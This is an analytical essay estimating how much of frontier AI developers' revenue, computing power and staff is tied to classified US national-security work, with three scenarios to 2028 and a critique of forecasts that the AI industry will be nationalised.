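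The Pentagon's AI Arsenal could change national security's share of AI computing more than any model contract. It would pay for government-owned supercomputers in buildings approved for highly classified intelligence. At an assumed $30 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, its $29.5 billion would buy roughly 0.5 to 1 gigawatt (calculated). The upper end slightly exceeds the size of Colossus 2 in September 2026.

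The Pentagon's AI Arsenal request would buy a lot of computing power for a government, but much less by the industry's standards. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*, SpaceX, the parent company of one AI developer, had $20.74 billion in capital spending in 2025, over half of it on AI. The Pentagon's request exceeds that total. But Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to rent computing power, and two years of that rent would cost about as much as the whole request (calculated).

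### Staff

Frontier developers don't disclose how many of their employees hold security clearances, but we can estimate Anthropic's total workforce from its revenue. In the year to September 2026, the company had revenue of about $35 billion, or $6.6 million per employee, which implies around 5,300 employees. The number that September was probably higher, because the company was hiring fast.

The half-dozen Anthropic engineers reportedly working inside the NSA would be about 0.1% of the company (calculated). Others must support the classified versions of Claude, work with government testers and manage secure facilities. If 25 to 150 employees in total have security clearances, they make up 0.5% to 3% of the company (calculated). The real share could easily fall outside that range, which rests on one unconfirmed report and a guess about the total.

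Counting people may also become less informative. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. A very small team of cleared engineers could do a large project on a classified network if they can use AI agents there, but they would work much more slowly than their uncleared colleagues if security rules keep the agents out.

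### Leading models

The evidence on models is more direct, but developers are easier to count. Of the five leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), all but Meta have had models on classified networks or are covered by agreements for such networks. The May 2026 agreements cover OpenAI, Google and, through SpaceX, xAI. Anthropic's Claude was on the networks before then.

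Meta isn't among the companies in the May announcement, but agencies can install its Llama models without an agreement, so the true number of developers could be five. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, have models whose classified use is publicly confirmed.

Classified testing adds little to this count, because officials don't appear to have published which models they have tested in classified environments.

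Counting individual models would be even less reliable, because each developer sells several and a secure network may run one that the developer has already replaced in its commercial service. The 80% figure therefore doesn't mean that 80% of the newest models are on classified networks.

### Touching a route and leaving civilian law

None of these counts measures how much activity stops being subject to civilian law. OpenAI kept selling o3 to the public after Los Alamos installed its copy, and officials do not appear to have classified any developer's main commercial model.

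Developers earn much less from work that moves outside civilian law than they earn from the government overall. Anthropic's figure of less than 1% for government revenue includes ordinary software for civilian agencies, and GenAI.mil does not handle classified data. If government work made up 1% of a developer's revenue and half of that were classified, 0.5% of its revenue would come from work under secrecy rules (calculated). Similarly, a cleared engineer who spends one day of a five-day week on a secret network works outside it on the other four.

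The main exception is variants that developers build for agencies under contract. Developers have announced a few, including Claude Gov, but the public doesn't know how many exist or which parts are secret.

The June export order kept Fable off the market for 18 days, or 5% of a year (calculated), without making anything secret. It affected far more users than any defence contract did, but a count of those contracts would not include it.

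### Three scenarios

The estimates below are ranges for what could happen by about the end of 2028 under stated assumptions. They do not measure how likely each scenario is.

| Measure (calculated) | Present contracts continue | Classified versions become routine | A legal order covers whole models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 0.1–2% | 1–3% | 9–26% if only foreign users lose access; 25–75% if everyone does |
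| Computing power | 0.05–1% | 2–5% | 25–75% |
| Staff | 0.5–3% | 2–8% | 20–60% |
| Leading developers affected | Four of five | Five of five | One to five, depending on the order |
| Commercial models leaving ordinary civilian treatment | None | None, though each has a secret variant | Every model the order names |

**Present contracts continue.** This scenario assumes that government work grows about as fast as developers' other work, so today's shares stay the same. The amounts could still grow very quickly. If a developer's total revenue tripled, its defence revenue would triple too.

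**Classified versions become routine.** In this scenario, each leading developer makes a classified version of every major model, and the agencies pay for continual updates. Subtracting the $46 billion for the AI arsenal from the Pentagon's $58.5 billion request for AI and command systems leaves $12.5 billion (calculated). If frontier developers received between a tenth and a third of that each year, they would earn $1.25 billion to $4.2 billion. Dividing those amounts by about $137 billion, the sum of OpenAI's reported $70 billion and four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, gives the 1% to 3% in the table. The share would be lower if commercial revenue kept growing quickly.

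The scenario assumes that Congress funds the AI Arsenal, that the developers have 20 to 30 gigawatts of computing capacity running by then, and that a company of Anthropic's present size has 100 to 400 cleared staff. Such a company would have a substantial defence business but would still do more than 90% of its work for other customers.

**A legal order covers whole models.** Suppose the Commerce Department or the State Department restricted each developer's newest models, and those models brought in 25% to 75% of revenue. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's sales in 2025, so foreign customers brought in roughly 35%. If developers could reliably identify foreign users, an order restricting those users' access would affect 9% to 26% of revenue. A developer that couldn't identify them might have to shut the models off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June, which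 would affect the full 25% to 75%. The computing range assumes that the models use computing in proportion to revenue, and the staff range is a guess at how many employees need access to the models.

The most plausible large change seems to be that classified versions of AI models become routine. The White House wants agencies to adopt new models quickly, several developers have signed up, and NNSA already has a cloud for nuclear weapons data. A lasting order covering whole models would face serious legal objections, and developers would lose far more money by complying than they could earn from the Pentagon. However, such an order could take effect immediately, while secure data centres take years to build.

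### Forecasts of nationalisation

Some commentators expect the government to take much more control than any of these contracts gives it. Their forecasts are about who will own or direct AI development, so they can't be compared directly with the shares above.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks the American government is unlikely to seize a developer but that nationalisation "has already begun". He counts equity stakes, subsidies, dependence on government purchases, export controls and national-security vetoes as nationalisation, and cites reports that OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5% stake. Kalash is right that governments can gain influence without buying a company. But under a definition this broad, nearly every maker of advanced chips is already partly nationalised. A non-voting 5% stake would not change any of the four shares,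 because it would not turn any commercial work into defence work.

OpenAI's Sam Altman has said it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes him as saying that nationalisation "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Palantir's Alex Karp warned that technology companies could provoke nationalisation if they eliminated office jobs while refusing to help the military. These are informed opinions, with no model or probability estimate behind them. Both men know the officials involved, and their companies could gain or lose a lot from what those officials decide.

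Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a more testable forecast in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected rapid progress to alarm officials, and some form of government AGI project to follow by 2027 or 2028. Officials are now more worried, but they have responded with testing, purchases and restrictions, and have left private companies to build the models.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues from history that governments absorb technologies that threaten their monopoly on force, such as tanks, missiles and supercomputers. He therefore expects national-security agencies to gain control over frontier AI, and writes that "this will happen". He observes that officials often partly reverse their restrictions, but some part usually remains. The June export order fits this pattern well, since Anthropic got its models back after promising the government more access and computing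 power.

Leicht's historical argument is weaker than he suggests, because his examples are technologies that governments did control. The American government relaxed its controls on encryption once businesses needed it, even though encryption also threatened intelligence agencies. Frontier AI resembles encryption in its commercial value and missiles in the harm it might do, so history supports either outcome. Leicht's prediction could also come true with little effect on revenue or staff, if officials mainly restrict who may use the most dangerous models and leave the rest to the companies.
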